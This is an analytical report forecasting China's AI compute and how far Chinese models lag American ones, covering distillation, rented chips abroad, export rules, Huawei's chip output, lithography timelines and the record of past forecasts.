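A rough calculation suggests that distillation supplied only a small part of the training data. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), Moonshot would have collected 46 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 320 times as many. But good examples are expensive to produce, and the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, need far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a lot in those stages.

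Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers' published research shows real innovation. Anthropic gives distillation more weight, listing it with talent and loopholes in the export controls as the reasons Chinese models are close to American ones. If distillation has the same effect as tripling a developer's compute, which fits Epoch AI's rough guess, the lag formula implies that losing it would eventually set a Chinese developer back three to six months. The length of the setback depends on how fast effective compute at the frontier grows.

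American developers have recently made distillation harder. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed its work, and that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of the safeguards, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These insiders may be blaming American companies for delays that had other causes, but their accounts suggest that distillation was useful enough that restricting it could delay a release.

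### Published methods and leaner models

Published research and efficient design don't add chips, so ChinaTalk's breakdown leaves them out. Their effect is also hard to separate from the progress that every developer makes. CSIS describes DeepSeek's R1 as comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which were about seven months older. Epoch AI estimated at the time that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. At that pace, matching a seven-month-old model takes about half the original compute, even without any innovations of DeepSeek's own. CSIS therefore found DeepSeek's low costs less surprising than that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them.

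Western researchers have reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and American companies began adapting its techniques for their own models. CSIS reports that some of DeepSeek's methods were new, and that American companies had already discovered others but kept them secret. Chinese developers can therefore sometimes rediscover what American companies don't publish, and they have plenty of people to do so. Chan notes that in 2022, as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

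At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, four months before K3 came out, Moonshot's chief executive described months of work on model design and training methods, according to DIGITIMES. Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to explain K3. One of Moonshot's designs greatly reduces the compute and memory needed to process texts of up to a million tokens.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was running late. The company says a new design lets the model, which is built on one with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. That would cut the number of parameters by a factor of 2.7 to 4. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory but not necessarily less arithmetic, because it can process the same text with the same parameters more than once.

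### The rule of 19 November 2026

The latest American rule sets a licensing threshold of about 760 H100s, which closes much of the legal route to rented compute. Its effects should show how much that compute mattered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials decide on applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also counts linked data centres as one.

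The threshold is low enough to matter, since 760 H800s would complete DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. But the rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, so ByteDance may be able to keep some of its foreign capacity.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November market rate of $7.19 an hour for a B300, that sum would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, equivalent to roughly 5,400 H100s, or about seven times the threshold. Long contracts are usually cheaper by the hour, so the actual number of chips was probably higher. The market rate fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, and The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have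 been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The fall could have other causes, but one would expect it if Chinese companies had been large customers.

Unnamed sources say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign compute entirely. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. An unnamed Reuters source said the rule could also push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Neither company has confirmed these forecasts. The rule can't be why Z.ai missed its November date, because it took effect only on the 19th and Z.ai's data centres had three months to comply.

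Losing rented compute may have too small an effect to notice across China as a whole. If developers lost all of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, they would have 36 per cent less compute. Under the lag formula, they would eventually fall another 1.4 to 2.3 months behind, and gaps between individual models have varied by much more than that. A developer that rented 80 per cent of its compute, however, would eventually fall five to eight months further behind if it lost that share. The effect should therefore be easiest to see at Moonshot.

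Even for Moonshot, a late K4 would not by itself show that rented compute mattered. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, the company planned to make K4 much larger than K3, so K4 might have taken longer anyway. The distillation safeguards also arrived at about the same time as the rule. Moonshot could also obtain a licence or find compute elsewhere. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was already looking for Nvidia chips in Europe before the rule. It has since stepped up that search and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

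The comparison with DeepSeek should help, because DeepSeek has owned large numbers of Nvidia chips for years and probably depends less on renting. The result at the end of June 2027 could be read as follows:

| Result by 30 June 2027 | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Moonshot lost its foreign compute and fell further behind, while DeepSeek kept pace | Rented compute mattered a lot |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek both fell further behind | Distillation safeguards or faster American progress mattered more |
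| Moonshot lost its foreign compute but released K4 by March, still about three months behind the frontier | Rented compute mattered less than insiders expected |
| Moonshot kept or replaced its foreign compute | No test took place |

On the Progress Index, Moonshot was 93 days behind on 3 December. If it released nothing better than K3.1 Pro by the end of June, it would be 302 days behind.

### Which routes can policy close?

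| Route | How quickly policy can close it | Would enough Chinese chips make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| New legal purchases | Within days | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | Within months | Yes |
| Distillation | Within months, but only partly | No |
| Smuggling | Over years, and only partly | Yes |
| Foreign chips already in China | Not at all | Yes |
| Published methods | Hardly at all | No |
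| Leaner models | Not at all | No |

Governments can stop legal sales almost immediately by refusing approval. Data centres are harder to police, but they are large, and their owners have a reason to comply because they could lose further supplies from Nvidia. Stopping distillation depends mostly on American developers, who can block suspicious customers but can't stop answering questions altogether. Smuggling is the hardest flow of chips to stop, especially if investigators detect only about a quarter of it.

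Export rules cannot remove the chips China already has, but those chips become less important as the world's stock grows. The 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally equal about 2.3 per cent of the 20 million that ChinaTalk uses as the world total. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, their share will fall below 0.3 per cent in two years.

If Chinese factories made enough good chips, developers would no longer need to buy, smuggle or rent foreign ones. They would still want to distil better models, read other people's research and use compute efficiently, because these methods help even developers with plenty of chips.

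More Chinese chips also don't necessarily mean more compute for Chinese developers, because the government can restrict imports. It has already held up H200 purchases, and *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to get round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Suppose Chinese factories make 500,000 more H100-equivalents than expected in a year, and the government responds by blocking the same amount of imports. Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking would have been much too low, but Chinese developers would have no more compute than before, and their chips would probably be less useful.

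## How much AI compute will China have by 2030?

Chinese factories will probably make less than a tenth of the world's new AI compute in 2030. Chinese developers will have more than that, because they also import and rent foreign chips. Recent scenarios imply that they could use about 4 to 25 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute by then, depending on American policy and Chinese chipmaking.

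### How many chips Huawei can make

The most detailed public forecast is by Epoch AI. It covers only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for about 80 per cent of the compute that Chinese chipmakers produce. Because memory is the scarcest input, Epoch AI first estimates how much of it Huawei can get, then works out how many chips that memory can equip and converts them into H100-equivalents. It then makes a similar calculation for Nvidia.

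For Chinese memory, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. These rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started by July, before much of that year's expansion. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth as much as CXMT.

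Together with stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory, this supply is enough for the 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. They average about 0.6 of an H100 each, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips averaging almost four H100s each, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

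The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make without foreign help, with every Ascend using Chinese HBM. In this scenario, Huawei's output is about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028, when Huawei makes just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

The reasons for the gap change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap has shrunk to 11-fold, but Nvidia's chips have improved so much that they get nine times as much processing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, for a total gap of about 100-fold. A forecaster who correctly predicted a huge expansion of Chinese memory production could therefore still overestimate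 how far Huawei would catch up.

The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating text. On the same path, the chips Huawei ships in 2028 have 3.2 per cent of the total memory bandwidth of those Nvidia ships.

### What if the forecast is four times too low?

The US Commerce Department's forecast of Huawei's 2025 output was too low by a factor of four, so an error of that size is reasonable to test. If Huawei's 2026 output were four times Epoch AI's estimate, it would be 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent of Nvidia's output. An error that large is unlikely so late in the year, but the same correction can be applied to later forecasts.

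| Case | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, central estimate | 880,000 | 4% |
| 2026, four times the estimate | 3.5 million | 15% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, four times that path | About 4 million | 4% |
| 2028, with huge HBM smuggling | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

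The smuggling case assumes that in 2028 Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. SMIC would also have to make logic dies for about eleven times as many chips.

The optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, above the 1.4 million in some existing estimates, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Even then, if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Nvidia would make about seven times as much compute as Huawei. If Nvidia's output only doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's would be 6 to 9 per cent of it.

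Underestimating Huawei's output matters less than it seems, partly because Nvidia is growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Huawei unexpectedly made 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and then stopped growing, while Nvidia grew at the industry's pace, Huawei's output would fall from 15 per cent of Nvidia's to less than 4 per cent by 2028.

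Chinese chips are also weaker than Nvidia's, so a large error in forecasting their number can be a small error in compute relative to Nvidia's output. A forecast that missed a million Ascend 950s would be off by the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, which is as much computing power as Nvidia ships every eight days. The gap per chip is also growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have 17.5 times the rated computing power of Huawei's in 2027, up from almost seven times now.

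An error about Huawei's growth rate would matter much more than a one-off surprise in its level of output. If Nvidia's output doubled every year, Huawei would have to multiply its own by 4.5 every year to match Nvidia's in 2030. Even if Huawei started from four times its estimated output, it would have to multiply that output by 3.2 every year. Measured by rated processing power, Huawei's output grew by at most 70 per cent between 2025 and 2026.

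The path with only Chinese HBM is more doubtful than the rest of Epoch AI's forecast because it leaves out chips with slower memory. SemiAnalysis also left them out of its 2026 forecast, and Huawei got around the HBM limit by redesigning its chip. In 2026 Huawei is making about three chips with slower memory for every one with Chinese HBM. If it kept that ratio in 2028, its output would be closer to 4 per cent of Nvidia's than to the 1 per cent on this path. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but the company could change them. Epoch AI presents the 1 per cent path as a baseline, but it is probably closer to a minimum than to the most likely outcome.

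The forecast could also be too high. CXMT and SMIC both depend on ASML's machines, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to them. According to Tom's Hardware, it would also ban servicing the machines they already have. If the bill became law and ASML complied, China's memory expansion could slow quickly.

Other optimistic assumptions lead to a similar result. TrendForce summarises a comparison that assumes Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it describes as highly optimistic. If all 4 million were as powerful as the Ascend 950, they would equal about 2 million H100s, or roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's likely output that year. If they were all the next model, which is twice as powerful, the figure would be about 8 per cent. Epoch AI kept its headline estimates when it updated its report on 24 September 2026, the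 same month Huawei brought forward its next training chip.

### When will China make its own lithography machines?

China can expand its most advanced chipmaking only as far as its supply of foreign lithography machines allows. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chinese-made replacements would remove that limit, so China's advanced chipmaking capacity in the 2030s depends heavily on when they arrive.

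AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate, uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use, a much higher standard than a prototype or a few working chips. It forecasts that immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips will reach this standard around the mid-2030s, and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips towards 2040.

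The forecast uses two methods. One compares whole industries: it takes the year China began and adds the time the technology took to develop elsewhere. The other matches China's latest machine to an old ASML machine and measures how long ASML and its customers took to advance from that point.

In 2025 China had a prototype EUV machine that reportedly produced EUV light but no working chips. AI Futures Project considers it comparable to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those shipments. If China took as long, it would begin commercial 5 nm production with its own EUV machines between 2037 and 2039.

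| Technology | Method | Years needed elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm | Whole industry | 30 or 27 | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm | Matching machine | 8 or 11 | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Whole industry | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Matching machine | 12 or 14 | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

The earliest DUV date, 2032, is based on China matching the original developers' pace since 2002, when the state-backed company SMEE was founded, but China has been slower. Its best reported DUV machine, a 28 nm prototype from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng, resembles ASML's machines of 2007. The global industry reached that stage 19 years after its first DUV research machine, while China took 23 years from SMEE's founding. If China only matches ASML's pace from now on, 2036 is more realistic than 2032.

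Using ASML as the only reference case also makes the forecast somewhat too favourable to China, unless China has advantages that ASML lacked. ASML is the only company to have built commercial EUV machines, while Canon and Nikon failed. A forecaster can estimate from ASML's history how long success takes, but not how often such projects fail.

China has several advantages that ASML lacked when it was developing EUV machines. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's early attempt to generate EUV light from xenon rather than tin. They can take apart ASML's older machines, buy used components and hire the company's former employees. People involved in the Chinese EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees' knowledge. Hackers have also broken into ASML more than once. Chinese companies can expect to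 sell more than 100 machines a year to domestic chipmakers, whereas ASML's early customers wanted only tens.

The main reason to expect a later date is that lithography machines improve through use in factories. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, and SMEE has sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines. China's suppliers are also less experienced than the German companies that made ASML's lasers and optics. AI Futures Project notes that SMIC is reportedly testing Yuliangsheng's prototype, and considers widespread adoption by SMIC a better sign of progress than the announcement of a new machine.

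Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that by 2030 it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. His EUV prediction hardly conflicts with AI Futures Project's, because ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. The two forecasts differ more on DUV, though both could be right if Patel means machines that work but make few chips. If he means machines in large-scale use at 7 nm, Chinese companies would have to do in five years what took ASML and its customers 8 to 11.

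The Chinese government is even more ambitious and wants its EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, although people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes a long series of similar rumours that proved false. It also points out that China made its 7 nm chips on imported ASML machines, so the chips are not evidence that China can build such machines itself.

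A Chinese machine could nevertheless produce a 7 nm chip well before 2033. Yuliangsheng reportedly aims to mass-produce its 28 nm machine as early as 2027, and multipatterning could let it print finer circuits, though with poor yields. Such a chip would not show that the mid-2030s forecast was wrong. Even if Patel is right about DUV, machines that become available in 2030 will add little to China's stock of compute that year, because factories still have to install them, tune them and run wafers through them.

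### What could make Chinese output grow faster?

China's best chance of improving its chips without EUV is to stack logic dies, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. Two layers made with an older process can hold as many transistors in a given area as one layer made with a much newer process. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 per cent less power. It wants its stacked chips to match the transistor density of a single-layer 1.4 nm chip by 2031. China's packaging industry is strong, and most die-bonding machines are exempt from export controls.

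AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If a factory paired dies at random, both would work in about half of the phone stacks, about 12 per cent of stacks with dies the size of the Ascend 950's, and fewer than 2 per cent of stacks with 800-square-millimetre dies. Factories can avoid much of this waste by testing dies before bonding them, but they can't avoid the failures that bonding itself causes.

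Timing is a bigger problem for any forecast that ends in 2030, because Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip that year. Nvidia is due to ship stacked AI chips in 2028, with transistors about twice as dense in each layer. Stacking could therefore raise Huawei's output substantially in the 2030s without much improving its position relative to Nvidia.

Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current system links 72 chips with its fastest connections, while Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, so its performance depends heavily on software. Better software would get more useful work out of the same number of H100-equivalents, but a forecast of rated processing power would not include that gain.

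The Chinese government is already funding chip development through the third phase of the Big Fund, its main investment vehicle for chips, which has $48 billion to spend and names lithography as one of its targets. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, puts planned investment in computing infrastructure at $532 billion over five years. Government money is especially useful for machines and components that won't make a profit for a decade, the kind that ASML's suppliers were reluctant to develop. But Nvidia's three memory suppliers also plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030, so Chinese spending has to outpace growing competitors here too.

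China's large electricity supply helps less while chips are scarce. AI Futures Project acknowledges China has a big energy advantage, but expects the United States to find enough power for its data centres through 2028. After that, a shortage of electricity could slow the growth of American compute just as Chinese factories are making more chips. Plentiful power would also let Chinese companies run many inefficient chips that would be too expensive to run elsewhere.

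AI is the hardest of these factors to forecast. It can already help write the millions of lines of code that EUV machines need, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. AI Futures Project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. But ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can use the same tools, so AI would narrow the gap only if it helped followers more than leaders. That is plausible for lithography, where Chinese engineers are trying to reproduce a machine that already exists, but chips still have to go through slow physical tests.

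### China's share of the world's compute

The AI Futures Project expected China to keep its 15 per cent share of the world's advanced AI compute through 2027. Whether the forecast has been accurate so far depends on which chips count as China's.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| All chips inside China | About 9% |
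| Compute delivered to China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Chips inside China and chips rented abroad | About 14% |

The ownership figure and the estimate of deliveries come from Epoch AI, and the latter includes chips that China makes for itself. The other two figures follow from ChinaTalk's data. On these figures, the forecast of 15 per cent looks about right if it includes rented chips, and too high by half or more if it doesn't. China's share by number of chips is about 18 per cent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so the average chip China has acquired is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

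China's share of AI compute is probably falling. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72 per cent since 2022. Huawei's output also implies a decline unless China's imports and rentals grow quickly. If Huawei makes 80 per cent of Chinese compute, all Chinese chipmakers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of installed AI computing capacity at up to two-thirds. If its share of new production is similar, the world will make about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and China will make about 3 per cent of them.

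Those additions would raise the world's stock from 20 million to about 55 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese developers gained only Chinese-made chips, their stock would grow from 2.8 million to 3.9 million, and their share would fall from 14 to 7 per cent in one year. To keep a 14 per cent share, they would need another 3.8 million H100-equivalents from abroad.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so approval would give Chinese companies as much compute as Huawei makes in eight months. Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking can't predict whether the government will approve the imports.

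China's official figures offer a partial check on these estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaFLOPS of AI compute in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, and that IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the year-end figure at 1,590. If both figures count the same things, IDC's forecast was about a third too low. The official total is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

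Hart reports that China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030. On the same measure, that is about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026 alone. China could comfortably beat this target and still have a much smaller share of the world's compute than it has today.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, forecasts the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies. The forecast for 2027 is 7 to 1 if the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent chips from big American cloud providers, and 12 to 1 if the government enforces strict controls. If the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's compute, China's share would be 11 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second, both below AI Futures Project's 15 per cent.

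By 2030 the range is much wider:

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking expands successfully | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 5 times | 17 times |

On the same assumption, these ratios correspond to Chinese shares of about 25, 15, 15 and 4 per cent. The 25 per cent share would leave nothing for the rest of the world unless some chips are counted twice, once for the United States, where they are installed, and once for the Chinese companies that rent them.

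Rhodium's fivefold gap between American and Chinese compute, under strict controls and successful Chinese chipmaking, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 50 million in 2027 and 100 million in each of the next three years, and three-quarters of them go to the United States, the American stock would grow by about 280 million by the end of 2030. A fivefold gap would require China to have about 56 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 million in 2030 and far fewer in earlier years, so even 30 million for all of China would be a generous estimate, and the gap would be more than ninefold. A fivefold gap would require either faster Chinese expansion than in Epoch AI's optimistic case or much slower growth in the United States.

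Rhodium's scenarios also suggest that the tighter the controls, the more a forecast of China's total compute depends on predicting its chipmaking correctly. If Chinese companies can rent American compute, successful chipmaking at home narrows the gap only from 5 times to 3 times. Under strict controls, it narrows the gap from 17 times to 5 times.

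## Do forecasts of Chinese AI models show the same errors?

Forecasts of Chinese AI models show only partly the same errors. In 2023 and 2024, well-informed people greatly underestimated Chinese models, putting them two or more years behind American ones. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most of the clear errors were overestimates, as commentators announced that China had caught up or soon would. This record doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate Chinese AI.

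The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient measure because it covers the whole period since 2023. Before the 2026 releases, Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged on this index by an average of seven months and at most 14. The estimates by CAISI and scaling01 suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. As with chips, a forecast counts as too low if China did better than the forecaster expected.

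### Years behind

The pessimism of 2023 followed a period of optimism about China. According to China Leadership Monitor, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, suggested in its final report that China was poised to overtake the United States in making AI advances. The commission pointed to China's share of highly cited papers and its investment in start-ups. Opinion became pessimistic after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Chinese companies had nothing comparable.

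*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023) reported that Chinese researchers thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind, and concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". It cited real embarrassments. Admirers of the Chinese model WuDao 2.0 had praised it for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models, so the count meant little. At the launch of its chatbot Ernie Bot, the Chinese company Baidu showed only recorded demonstrations.

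Even the evidence available in 2023 suggested a smaller gap. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from that same month, Ding said that Chinese equivalents of GPT-3 had arrived one and a half to two years after the original. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap since then has never exceeded 14 months, so "at least two years" was too high by at least ten months. But the article was right that China did not look ready to surge ahead.

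Ding expected the lag to last. A review of 26 Chinese language models had found none trained on human ratings of their answers, the technique that turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Ding suspected that the technique required engineering know-how that was hard to get from a paper, and thought that Chinese companies couldn't benefit from open-source development at the time. Nineteen months later, DeepSeek published a reasoning model that anyone could download.

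Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, also said in early 2024 that China was at least two years behind. A reporter for Fortune (2024) agreed after visiting an AI conference in Shanghai, where an image generator produced a baby with bright fuchsia skin when asked for one with brown hair. If Tsai meant a backward-looking gap, he was claiming that Chinese models were no better than American models of early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If he meant a forward-looking gap, he was predicting that Chinese developers would need until at least 2026 to match the best American models of early 2024.

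Both readings were too low, because about a year later R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was stronger than anything available when Tsai spoke. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives R1's published scores as 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with o1's 79.2, and 49.2 per cent on a software-repair test, compared with o1's 48.9. On other tests, o1 scored slightly higher.

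The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different kind of error in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) counts this prediction among the essay's main misses, along with the failure to foresee that Chinese developers would innovate independently. An AI model did most of Harris's scoring, but these two misses are easy to confirm. Open models did well partly for commercial reasons. Jenny Xiao, an investor and co-author of the 2023 article, told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers had no choice but to release open models, because neither consumers nor companies in China pay for software.

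### From "years behind" to "caught up"

Expert opinion changed quickly after R1. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the conventional wisdom had until recently been that China was years behind, but that most experts now thought it was at most six to nine months behind, "if at all". In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated a gap of three to six months. These were estimates of the current gap rather than forecasts, and they were close to the gap in Epoch AI's index.

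Predictions of a Chinese lead have been less accurate. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. Before the grading, its publisher explained that the result should cover broad ability and last through routine updates, and that a "narrow subtask win" would not count. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then took first place on a leaderboard for web-page code. The forecast was a miss by the publisher's earlier standard, but State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded it a hit, one of only two among that year's ten forecasts, while conceding that K3 led on only one task.

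Others could reasonably score these forecasts differently. Stanford's *AI Index*, as quoted by Futurism, found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 and that the two countries had since traded first place several times. Stanford's comparison was based on people's votes. On Epoch AI's index, American models led throughout. A forecast of parity in 2025 was therefore right by Stanford's measure but wrong by Epoch's, which is the better guide to performance on difficult work.

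The boldest claims came with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the launch. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". A summary by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The newsletter Interconnects was more careful, estimating that K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. K3's preliminary ECI score implied a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

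Before that score was known, scaling01's readers guessed that K3 would score 158 to 159, another analyst guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01 guessed 156 to 157. K3 scored 155.5, below all three guesses. The readers' error of about three points equals roughly two and a half months of progress at Moonshot's usual pace. The score's 90 per cent interval reached 158.2, so the two lower guesses could still turn out to be right.

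At least one recent forecast underestimated Chinese models. In July scaling01 also argued that American companies were holding back much stronger models, and that nobody would be talking about a Chinese catch-up if Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 were already out. Fable 5.1 came out around the start of September, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched it on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index 52 days later.

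| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | At most 14 months | Too low by 10 months or more |
| Early 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | At least two years behind | At most 14 months | Too low by 10 months or more |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Open models will fade | Best open models months behind the frontier | Too low |
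| 2025 | State of AI Report | Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | First on one task only | Too high by its first standard |
| July 2026 | Axios | American lead gone | Four to six months behind | Too high |
| July 2026 | scaling01's readers | K3 scores 158–159 | 155.5 | Too high by about 3 points |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Next American models end talk of a catch-up | One matched within two months | Too low |

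The forecasts made before R1 were all too low, and most of those made after it were too high. American officials' estimates of Huawei's output also went from far too low in June 2025 to far too high that December. In both fields, forecasters who had been surprised by China tended to overcorrect. Ding's 2023 warning that people overhype China every time a new Chinese model appears was poor advice for 2024 but would have been useful in July 2026.

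### The forecast in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) made the most accurate forecast. In April 2025 it predicted that the leading Chinese laboratory would be about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, which is in the middle of the four-to-eight-month range. It also predicted that China would have about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. That is between the 9 per cent now inside the country and the 14 per cent China has when rented chips are included.

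In the scenario, China achieves the six-month lag without much government help. The Chinese government then starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and directs over 80 per cent of new chips to one site. In February 2027 its spies steal the parameters of the best American model. The later forecast of a three-to-six-month lag through 2028 depends on this concentration of compute. China's AI companies have not merged so far, yet the lag in December 2026 is still only three to seven months. If it stays there without a merger, the forecast of the lag will have been right even though the merger it assumed was unnecessary.

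*AI 2027* was less accurate about competition within the United States. It predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the actual lead at roughly zero to two months and did not grade the Chinese lag.

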